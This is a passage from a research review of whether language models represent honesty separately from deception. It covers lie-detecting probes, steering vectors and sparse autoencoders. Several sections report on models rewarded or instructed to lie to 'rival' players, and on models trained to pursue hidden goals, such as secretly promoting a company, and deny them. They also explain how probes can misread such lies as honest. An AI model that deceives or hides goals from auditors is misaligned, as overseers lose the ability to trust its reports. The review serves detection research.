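When given only the statement, the probes classified about half of the misleading answers as honest. This is unsurprising, because a true statement about LEDs is misleading only as an answer to a question. When the question was included, the probes flagged many more misleading answers and fewer honest ones.

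So the probes did not simply classify deception without falsehood as honest, but it is less clear what they detected. Many of the misleading answers don't address the question. For example, when the question is what a hippopotamus eats, one option is that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. The probes may have flagged irrelevance, and the experiment included no irrelevant but innocent answers to test this. If the probes also flagged such answers, the result would support the prediction that harmless oddities look deceptive.

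### Statements that are neither true nor false

A model can also make a statement it has no information about. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) calls a statement true for a model if the model's knowledge supports it strongly enough, and false if that knowledge supports its negation strongly enough. Statements that meet neither condition form a third class. The paper's examples of this class use invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

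A probe with two classes has to label such a statement true or false, and may do so confidently. In one example from Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, ordinary probes also gave confident labels to the words "the city of", before the sentence had claimed anything. The researchers instead trained three probes, each separating one class (true, false or neither) from the other two, on 16 models. They conclude that models have a distinct signal for "neither" and encode truth and falsehood asymmetrically.

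This evidence concerns truth rather than honesty, but the same difficulty applies. A falsehood signal may be absent because the model has learned that the statement is true, or only because it has learned nothing about Staakess. Distinguishing these cases would require a separate signal for truth.

### True answers that look deceptive

Role-play provides the clearest evidence that harmless but unusual text can score as deceptive. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer factual questions, both as ordinary assistants and as 15 characters who reject the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *1984*. They then tested eight earlier probes, including those of Zou and colleagues and of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.

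At first most of the probes did well, but only the false answers followed an instruction to play a character, so the probes could have succeeded by recognising that instruction. The researchers therefore put both the true and the false answers after the same character instruction. They also built a test in which the true answer broke a formatting rule. When the model was told to put the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, its reply was either "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, or "[11]", which follows the rule but is wrong.

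The table gives results for five earlier probes and a new one on Llama 3.3 70B. The values are AUROCs for ranking true answers as more honest than false ones, so a value below 0.5 means the false answers tended to get higher honesty scores.

| What the probe learned from | Separate instructions | Same character instruction | True answer breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and untruthful instructions, PCA | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
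| Honest and dishonest instructions, classifier | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Paired truthful and dishonest replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

In the bracket test, a harmless formatting mistake scored as more deceptive than a wrong answer. These probes seem to have given low deception scores to whatever complied with the instructions. If so, the prompt determines which answer is unmarked. When the prompt tells the model to answer as a flat-earther, for example, the false answer is the expected one.

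Unusual answers are not always a problem, though. In another test, the preceding conversation rewarded wrong answers until the model gave them a much higher probability than right ones. Two of the earlier probes, including the one trained on replies to "Did you lie?", still separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Compliance also mattered less in some other models. The probe trained on paired replies, which had the lowest score in the bracket test on Llama, scored 0.989 on Gemma 3 27B.

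The new probe's training data included questions that the model was told to answer wrongly. Right answers to these questions were labelled honest even though they disobeyed the instruction, so the honest answer was not always the compliant one. Across the three models, the new probe's average AUROC was at least 0.900 in both tests with characters.

Whether the earlier probes failed depends on what they were meant to detect. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. By that definition, the probes should flag the claims a model makes while playing a flat-earther. But Smith and colleagues argue that role-play by a model may involve no deceptive intent, so a low deception score for the flat-earther could be correct even though the claims are false.

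### Perfect aliasing

Jayabahu explains how such confusions can arise even when a probe makes no mistakes on its training data. In a simple game, a system prompt gives a model a secret bit (0 or 1), which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival.

| Listener | Secret bit | Answer the game calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

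Suppose a researcher trains a probe to read the secret bit, using only conversations with allies. The bit matches the required answer in every example, so the researcher cannot tell from the training labels which of the two the probe has learned. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

A small calculation shows what can go wrong. Let *t* be the secret bit and *p* the required answer, and suppose that the model's activations contain both. The probe's score is then some mixture of the two:

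*s* = α*t* + β*p*

With an ally, *p* = *t*, so *s* = (α + β)*t*. Any mixture with α + β above zero ranks these examples perfectly. With a rival, *p* = 1 − *t*, so

*s* = β + (α − β)*t*

If β is larger than α, the ranking reverses for rivals. For example, with α = 0.3 and β = 0.7, the scores for allies are 0 when the bit is 0 and 1 when it is 1. The scores for rivals are 0.7 when the bit is 0 and 0.3 when it is 1. The probe has an AUROC of 1 on allies and 0 on rivals, although the model's activations still contain the secret bit.

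Adding conversations with rivals, labelled with the true bit, to the training data makes the two labels differ. Jayabahu compared probes trained with and without these conversations on several models, always testing them on new conversations with rivals.

| Model | False answers to rivals | AUROC, trained on allies only | AUROC, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded for lying to rivals | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
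| Gemma-2-9B, instructed to lie to rivals | 80% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed to lie to rivals | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, same answer to every rival | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, same answer to every rival | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last two models had also been trained with rewards, but they learned to give every rival the same answer whatever the bit was. Their results show that a probe trained only on allies does not always reverse. Testing it on more conversations with allies doesn't reveal whether it will. In an instructed Llama model, two probes were perfectly accurate on allies but had AUROCs of 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals.

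Comparing the answers of the Gemma model that always lied to rivals with the output of the probe trained on allies would be misleading. The probe tends to read the bit as whatever the model falsely reported, so the lie would look honest. Perfect aliasing causes this error, although the same error would be expected if the model represented honesty only as the absence of deception. A probe trained only on rivals could likewise learn the opposite of the required answer, and would then fail on allies. Because aliasing can mislead a probe trained on either group, finding that a detector mistakes lies for honest answers does not show that the model represents deception more clearly than honesty.

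The probes trained on both kinds of conversation also had about twice as many examples, and Jayabahu did not test how much the extra examples helped. Because the prompt states the secret bit, the probes may be detecting a copy of it rather than anything like a belief. Training on both kinds also requires labelled lies, which may not be available for a model that has never been caught lying.

### A wider range of training examples

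The strongest evidence against the idea that new deception will look honest comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), which used a much larger training set. The set contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 groups, labelled by whether the model knowingly says something false. In nearly all of them, a reader can tell from the transcript alone that the statement is false. The researchers then tested their probes on falsehoods that a reader can't detect that way.

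They often added a follow-up question, such as "Did you respond truthfully?", and compared the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No". The comparison removes any effect that the conversation has on both scores equally, such as the effect of a suspicious topic. The follow-up question also turns an answer that only misleads, or says nothing, into a direct claim that can be true or false.

On political questions that Chinese models often answer falsely, the probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98 for every model except the smallest. The researchers also tested eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The AUROCs were between 0.90 and 0.997 for five, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for the last. Cooney and colleagues had built seven of the eight. In their own tests on models of this kind, two earlier detectors did no better than chance.

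These results show that deception doesn't always score as honest when it differs from the training examples. They are less clear evidence for the probes themselves, because on the hidden goals, comparing how likely the model was to answer "Yes" or "No" to the follow-up question worked about as well (median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe). Hollinsworth and colleagues also exclude misleading truths from their definition, and say that false alarms remain a problem for practical use.

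### Alarms and certificates

A defender of deception detectors can reply that this matters little, because a detector only needs to recognise deception, the marked concept. If the aim is to find suspicious answers for a person to check, honesty can be whatever the detector doesn't flag. Cooney and colleagues call this use the "weak hope" for lie detectors. A detector can work for this purpose even if it responds to general misbehaviour rather than lying, as long as false alarms are rare enough that someone can investigate the flagged answers.

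Their "strong hope" is that detectors will support confident claims about what a model believes, for example that it has no hidden goal, with at least 95 percent certainty. A detector can support such a claim only if its low scores are informative, as well as its high ones.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 answers are deceptive, and that a detector flags 73.2 percent of them and 1 percent of the honest ones. It flags about 37 deceptive answers and 10 honest ones, so 79 percent of flagged answers are deceptive. About 13 of the remaining 953 or so are deceptive, so a low score lowers the chance that an answer is deceptive from 5 percent to 1.4 percent.

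Now suppose that the 50 deceptive answers are of a new kind, which the detector flags no more often than honest ones. About 5 percent of the unflagged answers are still deceptive, so a low score is no evidence of honesty. We can't tell from the detector's output which of the two cases applies. Flags would still be useful for catching familiar kinds of deception, but to certify that a model is honest, we would need to know how often the detector catches the kinds of deception that might occur.

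Inferring honesty from a low score also requires knowing whether the score describes the model or only a character it has adopted. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their eighth model to steer business customers toward a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. With customers on a free plan, it behaved normally. At a threshold that flagged 2 percent of honest denials, the probe flagged 94 percent of the model's denials to business customers, but only 2 percent of its answers when users on the free plan asked about the same goal. The researchers suggest that the character the model adopts for these users may "believe" that it has no hidden goal. An auditor who questioned the model only on the free plan would have seen almost only low scores, even though the model was promoting Bird Labs to business customers.

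## Is steering toward honesty the same as steering away from deception?

Steering toward honesty is the same as steering away from deception when both use a single contrast vector, because the honesty vector is the exact negative of the deception vector. The model's behavior after steering therefore can't show which of the two concepts was responsible.

The two can differ if each pole has its own vector. With **a** and **b** again standing for the honest and deceptive displacements from a neutral baseline, the results are

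**h** + α**a** when steering toward honesty

**h** − α**b** when steering away from deception

The two changes differ by α(**a** + **b**), which is zero only if the two displacements are exact opposites. In the earlier example, **a** was (−1, 2) and **b** was (3, 2). With α = 1, steering toward honesty adds (−1, 2) and steering away from deception adds (−3, −2). Both move the model toward the honest end of the first coordinate. But steering toward honesty raises the second coordinate, which might stand for "honesty is the topic", while steering away from deception lowers it. A model writing a soup recipe might therefore start to discuss honesty when steered toward honesty, but not when steered away from deception.

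Most steering experiments use one contrast vector and compare adding it with subtracting it. This tests whether making a model more deceptive is as easy as making it less deceptive. The two effects can differ in size because behaviour doesn't change linearly with activations. For example, if a model almost never lies, steering can't reduce its lying much.

### Instructed and spontaneous deception

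In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Josiah Luikham compared adding and subtracting in the chat model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each system prompt described a scenario and stated a fact, and the user then asked about that fact. The instructed prompts also told the model to answer honestly, to fabricate (say something false) or to omit relevant information. The spontaneous prompts gave it a reason to deceive but no instruction. In one, the model compiles safety logs for a factory where a worker was injured because a machine guard failed, and reporting the failure will bring heavy fines.

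Luikham subtracted the mean activation of honest answers from that of deceptive ones, separately for instructed and spontaneous deception. At layer 35, the two resulting directions had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for random directions. The instructed and spontaneous directions therefore overlap, but each accounts for only a fifth to a quarter of the other's squared length.

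Luikham also trained probes to sort answers into three classes. The table shows the percentage of each class that they labelled correctly.

| Trained on | Tested on | Fabrication | Omission | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 92.5 | 77.1 | 94.5 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 100 | 92.0 | 94.0 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 16.4 | 39.3 | 99.5 |

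The 99.5 percent in the last row does not by itself show a clean signal of honesty, because a probe that called every answer honest would score 100 percent in that column. This probe missed most of the deceptive answers. If it labelled all the answers it missed "honest", only about 41 percent of its "honest" labels would be correct in a test with equal numbers of each class.

This result would be expected if the probe identified honesty by the absence of familiar signs of deception, but the probe may instead have learned to recognise the instruction to deceive, which the spontaneous prompts lack. Luikham offers two other explanations for why transfer worked better in the opposite direction. Spontaneous deception may leave subtler traces, so a probe that can detect them also detects the obvious ones. The labelling methods also differed, since a judge model labelled the spontaneous answers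 by their content, while the instructed answers were labelled according to the instruction.

A probe with only two classes, honest and deceptive, transferred better. Luikham trained it on the last token of the instructed prompts, and it had an AUROC of 0.918 on spontaneous answers. It correctly classified 96 to 98 percent of the honest answers but only 79 to 87 percent of the deceptive ones.

### The floor effect

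For steering, Luikham took the difference vectors from the last token of the prompt and added or subtracted them at layers 19 to 32. The judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for fabrication and for omission. Luikham also rated 120 answers by hand and agreed with the judge on whether an answer was deceptive 85 percent of the time for fabrication and 82 percent for omission.

Without steering, the average fabrication score on the spontaneous prompts was 6.2. Subtracting the instructed vector lowered it to 1.3, and adding the vector raised it to 84.8. The increase of 78.6 points is 16 times the decrease of 4.9, so judging by fabrication alone, the model seems far easier to push toward deception than toward honesty. For omission, the decrease was larger than the increase. The score started at 49.7, and subtracting the corresponding vector lowered it by 32.3 points to 17.4, while adding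 the vector raised it by 25.8 points to 75.5.

The difference between these results comes largely from the starting points. Fabrication could fall by at most 6.2 points but could rise by 93.8. One way to correct for this is to divide each change by the largest change possible:

share of room used going down = (start − end) / start

share of room used going up = (end − start) / (100 − start)

For fabrication, this gives 4.9/6.2, or 79 percent, for the decrease and 78.6/93.8, or 84 percent, for the increase. The table applies the same calculation to all results at this steering strength. For the instructed prompts, Luikham subtracted the vector when the model had been told to deceive and added it when told to be honest, so there was plenty of room for change in both directions.

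| Prompts | Deception | Vector from | Subtracting | Adding | Room used, down | Room used, up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | Fabrication | Instructed | 6.2 → 1.3 | 6.2 → 84.8 | 79% | 84% |
| Spontaneous | Fabrication | Spontaneous | 6.2 → 3.6 | 6.2 → 45.9 | 42% | 42% |
| Spontaneous | Omission | Instructed | 49.7 → 17.4 | 49.7 → 75.5 | 65% | 51% |
| Spontaneous | Omission | Spontaneous | 49.7 → 14.0 | 49.7 → 87.8 | 72% | 76% |
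| Instructed | Fabrication | Instructed | 91.0 → 6.9 | 0.4 → 78.3 | 92% | 78% |
| Instructed | Fabrication | Spontaneous | 91.0 → 37.8 | 0.4 → 22.4 | 58% | 22% |
| Instructed | Omission | Instructed | 79.9 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 82.1 | 82% | 82% |
| Instructed | Omission | Spontaneous | 79.9 → 40.2 | 2.3 → 80.9 | 50% | 80% |

Adding produced a larger share of the possible change in three rows, subtracting did in three, and the two were about equal in the remaining two. After accounting for the starting points, these results don't consistently show that deception is easier to induce than to suppress.

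The correction assumes that a fall from 6 to 3 is as large as a fall from 60 to 30. On a log-odds scale, which statisticians often use for percentages, the decrease in the first row is 1.6 and the increase is 4.4, so some asymmetry remains. But that scale is very sensitive near zero. If the lower score had been 0.1 instead of 1.3, the decrease would have been 4.2 and the asymmetry would have almost vanished. A judge model's average ratings aren't precise enough to settle this, and random vectors of the same strength moved the score to anywhere between 4.1 and 10.5.

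Luikham therefore looked separately at the spontaneous scenarios in which the unsteered model fabricated. Subtracting the instructed vector made 96.6 percent of these answers honest, and subtracting the spontaneous vector made 86.2 percent honest. (The percentages match 28 and 25 out of 29 scenarios.) Random vectors made 35 percent honest on average, presumably because some of the selected answers were borderline. Subtracting either vector can thus suppress fabrication in scenarios where the model would otherwise fabricate.

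The same problem occurs when a behavior is already near its maximum. *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning* (2026) describes steering a model that captions ambiguous pictures. Before steering, the model called the duck-rabbit drawing a duck 91.7 percent of the time. Steering it toward "duck" changed nothing, while steering it toward "rabbit" produced rabbit captions 33.3 percent of the time. Someone who saw only these changes might conclude that the model had a usable direction for rabbits but none for ducks.

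The vectors that worked best for steering came from the last prompt token. At layer 35, the instructed and spontaneous vectors from that token had a cosine with each other of only 0.05 for fabrication and 0.01 for omission, compared with about 0.5 for directions taken from the response. Both still changed deception in the intended directions, so more than one direction can apparently lead a model toward deception or away from it. However, these cosines come from a later layer than the ones Luikham steered at.

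### Less deception and more honesty

Steering away from deception no longer means steering toward honesty once the model's activations are far enough from their ordinary range. Luikham's judge scored how deceptive each answer was, and a low score doesn't guarantee a good answer. Subtracting a small amount of the spontaneous omission vector, taken from the response tokens, lowered the omission score from 49.7 to 37.4. Subtracting three times as much raised the score to 75.4 and lowered the average coherence rating from 100 to 56. Garbled text also leaves out the relevant facts, so it can get a high omission score.

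*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) scored honest and deceptive behaviour separately in a game where four AI players choose among four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which is worth more to a player who doesn't share it, and the fourth is a "death room" that costs a point. Only one player knows which room is the death room. The researchers counted this player as honest if it warned the others or steered them away, and as deceptive if it lured them in, misled them or stayed silent. They counted a run with both kinds of behaviour as mixed.

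Without steering, 86 percent of runs were deceptive when Qwen3.6-27B was the informed player. Casey and colleagues then steered the model toward honesty at increasing strengths.

| Strength | Deceptive runs | Honest runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a weak intervention) | 67% | 6% |
| 12 | 35% | 39% |
| 24 | 4% | 67% |
| 36 | 0% | 92% |

Raising the steering strength from 24 to 36 increased the share of honest runs by 25 percentage points, even though almost no runs were scored as deceptive at 24. Another 29 percent of runs at strength 24 were mixed, and in many of these the model directed another player toward the death room before giving a warning. About a third of the runs at that strength therefore still contained some deception, so the later gain in honesty doesn't mean that the model passed through a neutral state between deception and honesty. The scoring also left little room for neutral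 behaviour, because silence counted as deceptive.

The ambiguous pictures are a clearer example of a neutral outcome. For a drawing that can look like a young or an old woman, the captions in *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning* never specified either one before steering. Steering in either direction did not change this at any strength, although the captions began to mention different details, such as hair and lighting. Steering a model away from one pole does not necessarily move it to the other if it can stay neutral.

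Casey and colleagues used a steering method from Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. The method changes only some tokens. Let ρ be a token's position along the honesty direction, *m* the boundary that a classifier draws between honest and dishonest answers, and *s* a target among the honest ones. If ρ is below *m*, the method moves the token to *s*. Otherwise it leaves the token alone. The target is

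*s* = μ⁺ + ασ⁺

where μ⁺ and σ⁺ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest answers' positions and α is the strength. A second version reflects the token across the boundary, moving it from ρ to 2*m* − ρ. With *m* = 0 and *s* = 2, a token at −3 moves to 2 in the first version and to 3 in the second, while a token at −0.5 moves to 2 or to 0.5.

The first version roughly amounts to steering toward honesty, because its target depends on where honest answers fall. The second is closer to steering away from dishonesty, because it moves a token further the more dishonest the token looks. Both versions, as well as adding a fixed vector, made Llama-3.3-70B much more honest when instructed to hide a mistake. The three methods' best honesty scores ranged from about 62 to 77 out of 100. The choice of version may matter little here because both move activations along the same line, which comes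 from a contrast between honest and dishonest answers. If honesty had a component outside that line, neither version would change it.

### Vectors that work backwards

Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found many vectors that detect honesty but do not make a model more honest when added. Researchers usually name an honesty vector for what it detects, then assume that adding it will increase honesty. Torop et al. studied attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another. Each head produces its own small vector of activations, so researchers can compute a difference in means for it and steer that head alone.

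The researchers did this for five concepts (truthfulness, refusal, corrigibility, wealth-seeking and short-sightedness) in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. They kept only heads whose vectors detected the concept well, usually with an AUROC of at least 0.85, and steered each head at more than 40 strengths. For every model and concept, they found at least three "inverted" vectors, which suppressed the concept when added and promoted it when subtracted. One vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen had an AUROC of 0.97, but adding more of it made the model favour wealth-seeking answers less.

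Similarly, a thermostat's reading rises with the temperature of the room, but if someone warms the thermostat itself, the heating switches off and the room gets colder. It's not clear whether attention heads work like this, but Torop and colleagues found that steering with an inverted vector tended to shift later heads as if the concept were absent, even before the model had written anything. They used this shift to decide which vectors to reverse in an established method that steers many heads at once. Reversing them improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9 to 138 percent.

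The 45 inverted vectors in their main analysis don't show how common inversion is, because the researchers selected three for each of the 15 combinations of model and concept. A better estimate comes from a separate count in Gemma, where 42 of the 529 heads that detected a concept well had a strong inverted effect and 52 had a strong effect in the expected direction. Of the 91 vectors for the outputs of whole layers, none had a strong inverted effect and nine had a strong effect in the expected direction. Most researchers who steer for honesty, including Luikham, Casey and colleagues, use whole layers, where inversion seems to be much less of a problem.

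Inverted vectors show that researchers can't infer a vector's effect from its accuracy as a detector. Subtracting an inverted vector still has the opposite effect to adding it, so these vectors aren't evidence that the two poles have separate representations.

If models represent marked concepts more cleanly, those concepts might also be easier to steer. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested a related idea on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, including deception, agreeableness, talking like a pirate and writing in capitals. They compared how far apart the positive and negative examples of each behaviour were with how strongly the steered model showed it. The correlation was close to zero (−0.045). With 50 behaviours, the data are compatible with a correlation between about −0.3 and 0.2, so they rule out a strong relationship but not a weak one.

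Both measurements also have problems. Bas and Novak describe separation in one place as a distance between activations and in another as a difference in how strongly the examples express the trait. They measured success by the trait score after steering rather than the change in that score, so a trait the model already shows, such as agreeableness, could score well even if the vector did nothing. They also tested only positive steering strengths, so it remains unclear whether the same vectors suppress the behaviours as well as they induce them.

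Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reached the opposite conclusion with 36 sets of multiple-choice questions and Llama 2-7B-Chat. Steering was more reliable when the vector separated positive and negative examples better and when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions. The two studies' results may differ because Braun's index of separation accounts for the spread of the examples, whereas a raw distance doesn't. Two classes whose means are 4 units apart overlap heavily if each has a standard deviation of 4, but classes only 2 units apart barely overlap if the standard deviation is 0.5. Braun's results make it reasonable to expect that a cleaner contrast steers better, but separation is measured between the two poles, so it can't be attributed to honesty or deception alone.

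### Training for opposite effects

Rather than compute a vector and hope that it works equally well in both directions, Clark (2026), in *AntiPaSTO*, trained a model to respond in opposite ways to strengths of +1 and −1. The training data are 800 pairs of unfinished prompts that differ in a word, "honest" or "dishonest". Let **d** be the difference between a pair's activations without steering, and let **δ**₊ and **δ**₋ be the changes in that difference at the two strengths. The main part of the training objective rewards a negative value of

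cos(**δ**₊, **d**) × cos(**δ**₋, **d**)

The product is negative only when one strength increases the difference between honest and dishonest prompts and the other reduces it. Other terms keep the text coherent and keep the effects on the model's answers in order. As in contrast-consistent search, the training doesn't determine which end is honest, so Clark checks this afterwards with a few labelled examples.

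The method changed more answers on moral dilemmas than adding an ordinary contrast vector did, but the change was not specific to honesty. In Gemma-3-1B, steering reversed 29.9 percent of the answers on dilemmas involving honesty and 47.0 percent of the answers to control questions on topics such as arithmetic and favourite colours. In OLMo-3-7B-Think, positive steering had a larger effect than negative steering on both honesty and arithmetic. The average score on the honesty questions was −0.2 at a strength of −1, 0.0 without steering and 0.6 at +1, and the scores for correct arithmetic were −0.3, 0.1 and 0.7.

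Clark noticed that steering toward dishonesty often damaged the text sooner than steering toward honesty. If a fixed difference between the concepts caused this, it should recur whenever training is repeated. Across 500 training runs, only 8 percent of questions were consistently harder to steer in the same direction. For the others, the harder direction depended on the random starting values. The exception was the Qwen3 family, where steering toward dishonesty was easier on average. These results are only weak evidence against a general asymmetry in how easily models can be steered, because Clark's training objective pushes the two effects toward symmetry.

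*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that steering toward English was easier than steering away from it in all eight combinations of model and language pair that included English. In a small Llama model, for example, 35.9 percent of the tested range of settings worked when steering from Spanish toward English, compared with 20.2 percent in the other direction. Between Chinese and Spanish, neither direction was consistently easier. English is plausibly the default for these models, so the result suggests that a default can be easier to steer toward. With Luikham's instructed prompts, steering can also start from either honesty or deception, but steering toward honesty was not consistently easier.

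### A third condition

A vector built for a different purpose shows how a third condition can help separate the poles. Researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B tasks with a note saying either that a script would check the answer or that a person would evaluate it. They subtracted the mean activation for the "person" prompts from that for the "script" prompts. Adding the resulting vector made the model more likely to cause someone's death in a fictional scenario, and subtracting it made this less likely.

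The first vector might have increased harmful behaviour by steering toward automated grading or by steering away from human grading. To find out which, the researchers built a second vector from the "person" prompts and prompts that mentioned no grader. Steering toward the human grader with this vector also reduced harmful behaviour, but steering away from it didn't increase it. They concluded that the increase with the first vector came mostly from steering toward automated grading. Results from a set of text-adventure games were less clear.

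Geometry weakens this conclusion somewhat. The displacements from "no grader" to "script" and from "no grader" to "person" had similar lengths and a cosine of about 0.8, probably because both include the information that someone or something will grade the answer. If both have length 1, their difference has length

√(1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8) ≈ 0.63

Moving one unit away from "person" then moves the model only about 0.32 units toward "script" along the contrast, and about 0.95 units away from being graded at all. Steering away from the human grader may have had little effect because it mostly removed the grader. The pole shares would not have shown the behavioural difference either, because poles of equal length each contribute exactly half of the contrast.

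The notes also confounded the grader with the criterion, because the script checked whether an answer was correct while the person judged how good it was. In a follow-up with 48 tasks, another researcher varied the grader and the criterion separately. The original vector had a cosine of 0.76 with the correctness-versus-quality direction and 0.66 with the machine-versus-human direction. So even when a vector clearly affects behaviour, much of that effect may come from a difference not reflected in its name.

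For honesty, the same approach would require one vector from neutral to honest prompts and another from neutral to deceptive ones. Adding the first and subtracting the second would repeat the problem with the graders, because both vectors may include the information that honesty is the topic. Researchers would first have to remove what the vectors have in common, or scale them to move the model equally far along the contrast between honesty and deception. They would also need to start from situations where the model is honest about half the time, so that it can become either more or less honest.

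## Do sparse autoencoders find features for honesty as well as deception?

Probes and contrast vectors start from a comparison a researcher has chosen, usually honesty versus deception. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), which breaks activations into a few features from a large learned dictionary, needs no such comparison. Researchers work out afterwards what each feature responds to. If a model represents deception but not honesty, the SAE's dictionary should contain features for deception and none for honesty. However, both the design of most SAEs and the way people search them favour concepts that depart from a default.

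### How a sparse autoencoder works

The standard design, as Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, has an encoder and a decoder. For an activation **h**, the encoder computes the strength of each feature *i*:

*f*ᵢ = max(0, **w**ᵢ · **h** + *b*ᵢ)

This is the same sum that a probe computes, except that negative results become zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction **v**ᵢ by its strength and adds the results to a fixed offset **c**:

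**ĥ** = **c** + *f*₁**v**₁ + *f*₂**v**₂ + …

Training adjusts the weights, directions and offset to minimise the average of

‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ‖**v**ᵢ‖

The left term is the reconstruction error, and the right term is a penalty on active features, weighted by λ, that keeps most strengths at zero. Templeton and colleagues built dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, a chat model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations.

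The features come without names, so researchers collect the passages that activate a feature most strongly and write a short label for it, or have a language model write one.

### Why each pole needs its own feature

Suppose a model places texts on a single line, with lies at 3, soup recipes at 0 and frank confessions at −2. Since a strength can't be negative, an SAE with its offset at 0 needs two features that point in opposite directions:

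| Text | Position | Strength of feature pointing up | Strength of feature pointing down | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Soup recipe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Frank confession | −2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

If the dictionary is too small to include the downward feature, the SAE reconstructs confessions at 0, the same as recipes. The upward feature alone is enough if the opposition is privative, meaning that confessions actually lie at 0.

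It is tempting to reason backwards and conclude from a missing honesty feature that honesty is only the absence of deception. The offset makes this unsafe. With the offset at −2 instead of 0, a single upward feature reconstructs all three kinds of text, with strengths of 5 for lies, 2 for recipes and 0 for confessions. Both solutions have no reconstruction error, so training should favour the one with the lower charge. This depends on which texts are common:

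| 1,000 training texts | Total strength, offset 0 and two features | Total strength, offset −2 and one feature |
|---|---|---|
| 900 recipes, 50 lies, 50 confessions | 250 | 2,050 |
| 900 confessions, 50 lies, 50 recipes | 1,950 | 350 |

In one dimension, the offset that minimizes the sparsity penalty is the median of the data. A common training recipe starts the offset at the geometric median, the equivalent in many dimensions. So if an SAE is trained on the replies of a mostly honest assistant, the offset may absorb honesty and leave no separate feature for it, even though the model represents honesty well away from neutral text. Long and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they used an uninstructed assistant as their neutral condition.

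The way researchers interpret features adds a further bias. Templeton and colleagues write that "we understand features not activating as a default condition", and they treat active features as what needs explaining. This is sensible when almost every feature is inactive on almost every token, but it means researchers rarely study what the default consists of.

### Features that can go negative

Some newer SAEs allow negative strengths. In the common TopK design, the SAE keeps only the *k* largest values from the encoder and sets any negative ones to zero. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) argues that this rule either splits a two-sided concept into separate features or loses one side. AbsTopK instead keeps the *k* values furthest from zero, with their signs. If the encoder produces 3, −4, 1 and −0.5 and *k* is 2, TopK keeps 3 and 1, while AbsTopK keeps 3 and −4.

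To show that one feature can represent two opposite concepts, Zhu and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in the word "man" or "woman". One AbsTopK feature was positive on "man" and negative on "woman". They also compared AbsTopK with TopK and another non-negative design on six tasks at eight layers, two in each of four small models. AbsTopK had the best score in 40 of the 48 combinations and tied for best in one. Its score was best at all eight layers on spurious correlation removal, which tests whether deleting features can stop a classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue, such as using gender to tell professors from nurses.

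The man-woman feature is a single example, and it doesn't show that honesty and deception would share a feature. "Man" and "woman" both name something present. The method also doesn't ensure that a feature's two signs have opposite meanings. A feature could be positive for legal contracts and negative for birdsong, as long as the two rarely occur together.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, later trained both designs with the same recipe and found that the same change can increase reconstruction error.

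| Data | TopK error | AbsTopK error |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial, independent concepts | 0.447 | 0.318 |
| Artificial, overlapping concepts | 0.357 | 0.303 |
| Pythia-160M, a language model | 0.166 | 0.177 |
| DINOv2, an image model | 0.217 | 0.235 |

In the artificial data, every concept's strength was equally likely to be positive or negative, so all the concepts were two-sided. AbsTopK did better there and worse on real models, as we would expect if most concepts in real models were one-sided. But AbsTopK may also have done worse on real models because its encoder is harder to train. When a concept is absent, a TopK encoder can output any negative number, because the SAE sets negative numbers to zero, while an AbsTopK encoder has to output something close to zero. Nelson and colleagues suggest that differences in training explain why their result disagrees with the earlier one.

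In the same experiments, SAEs trained on Pythia from different random starting values had more similar features with AbsTopK than with TopK. The overlap between the features active on the same text was 0.63 with AbsTopK and 0.40 with TopK. If a second training run produces rather different features, the absence of an honesty feature from one dictionary is weaker evidence that the model lacks one.

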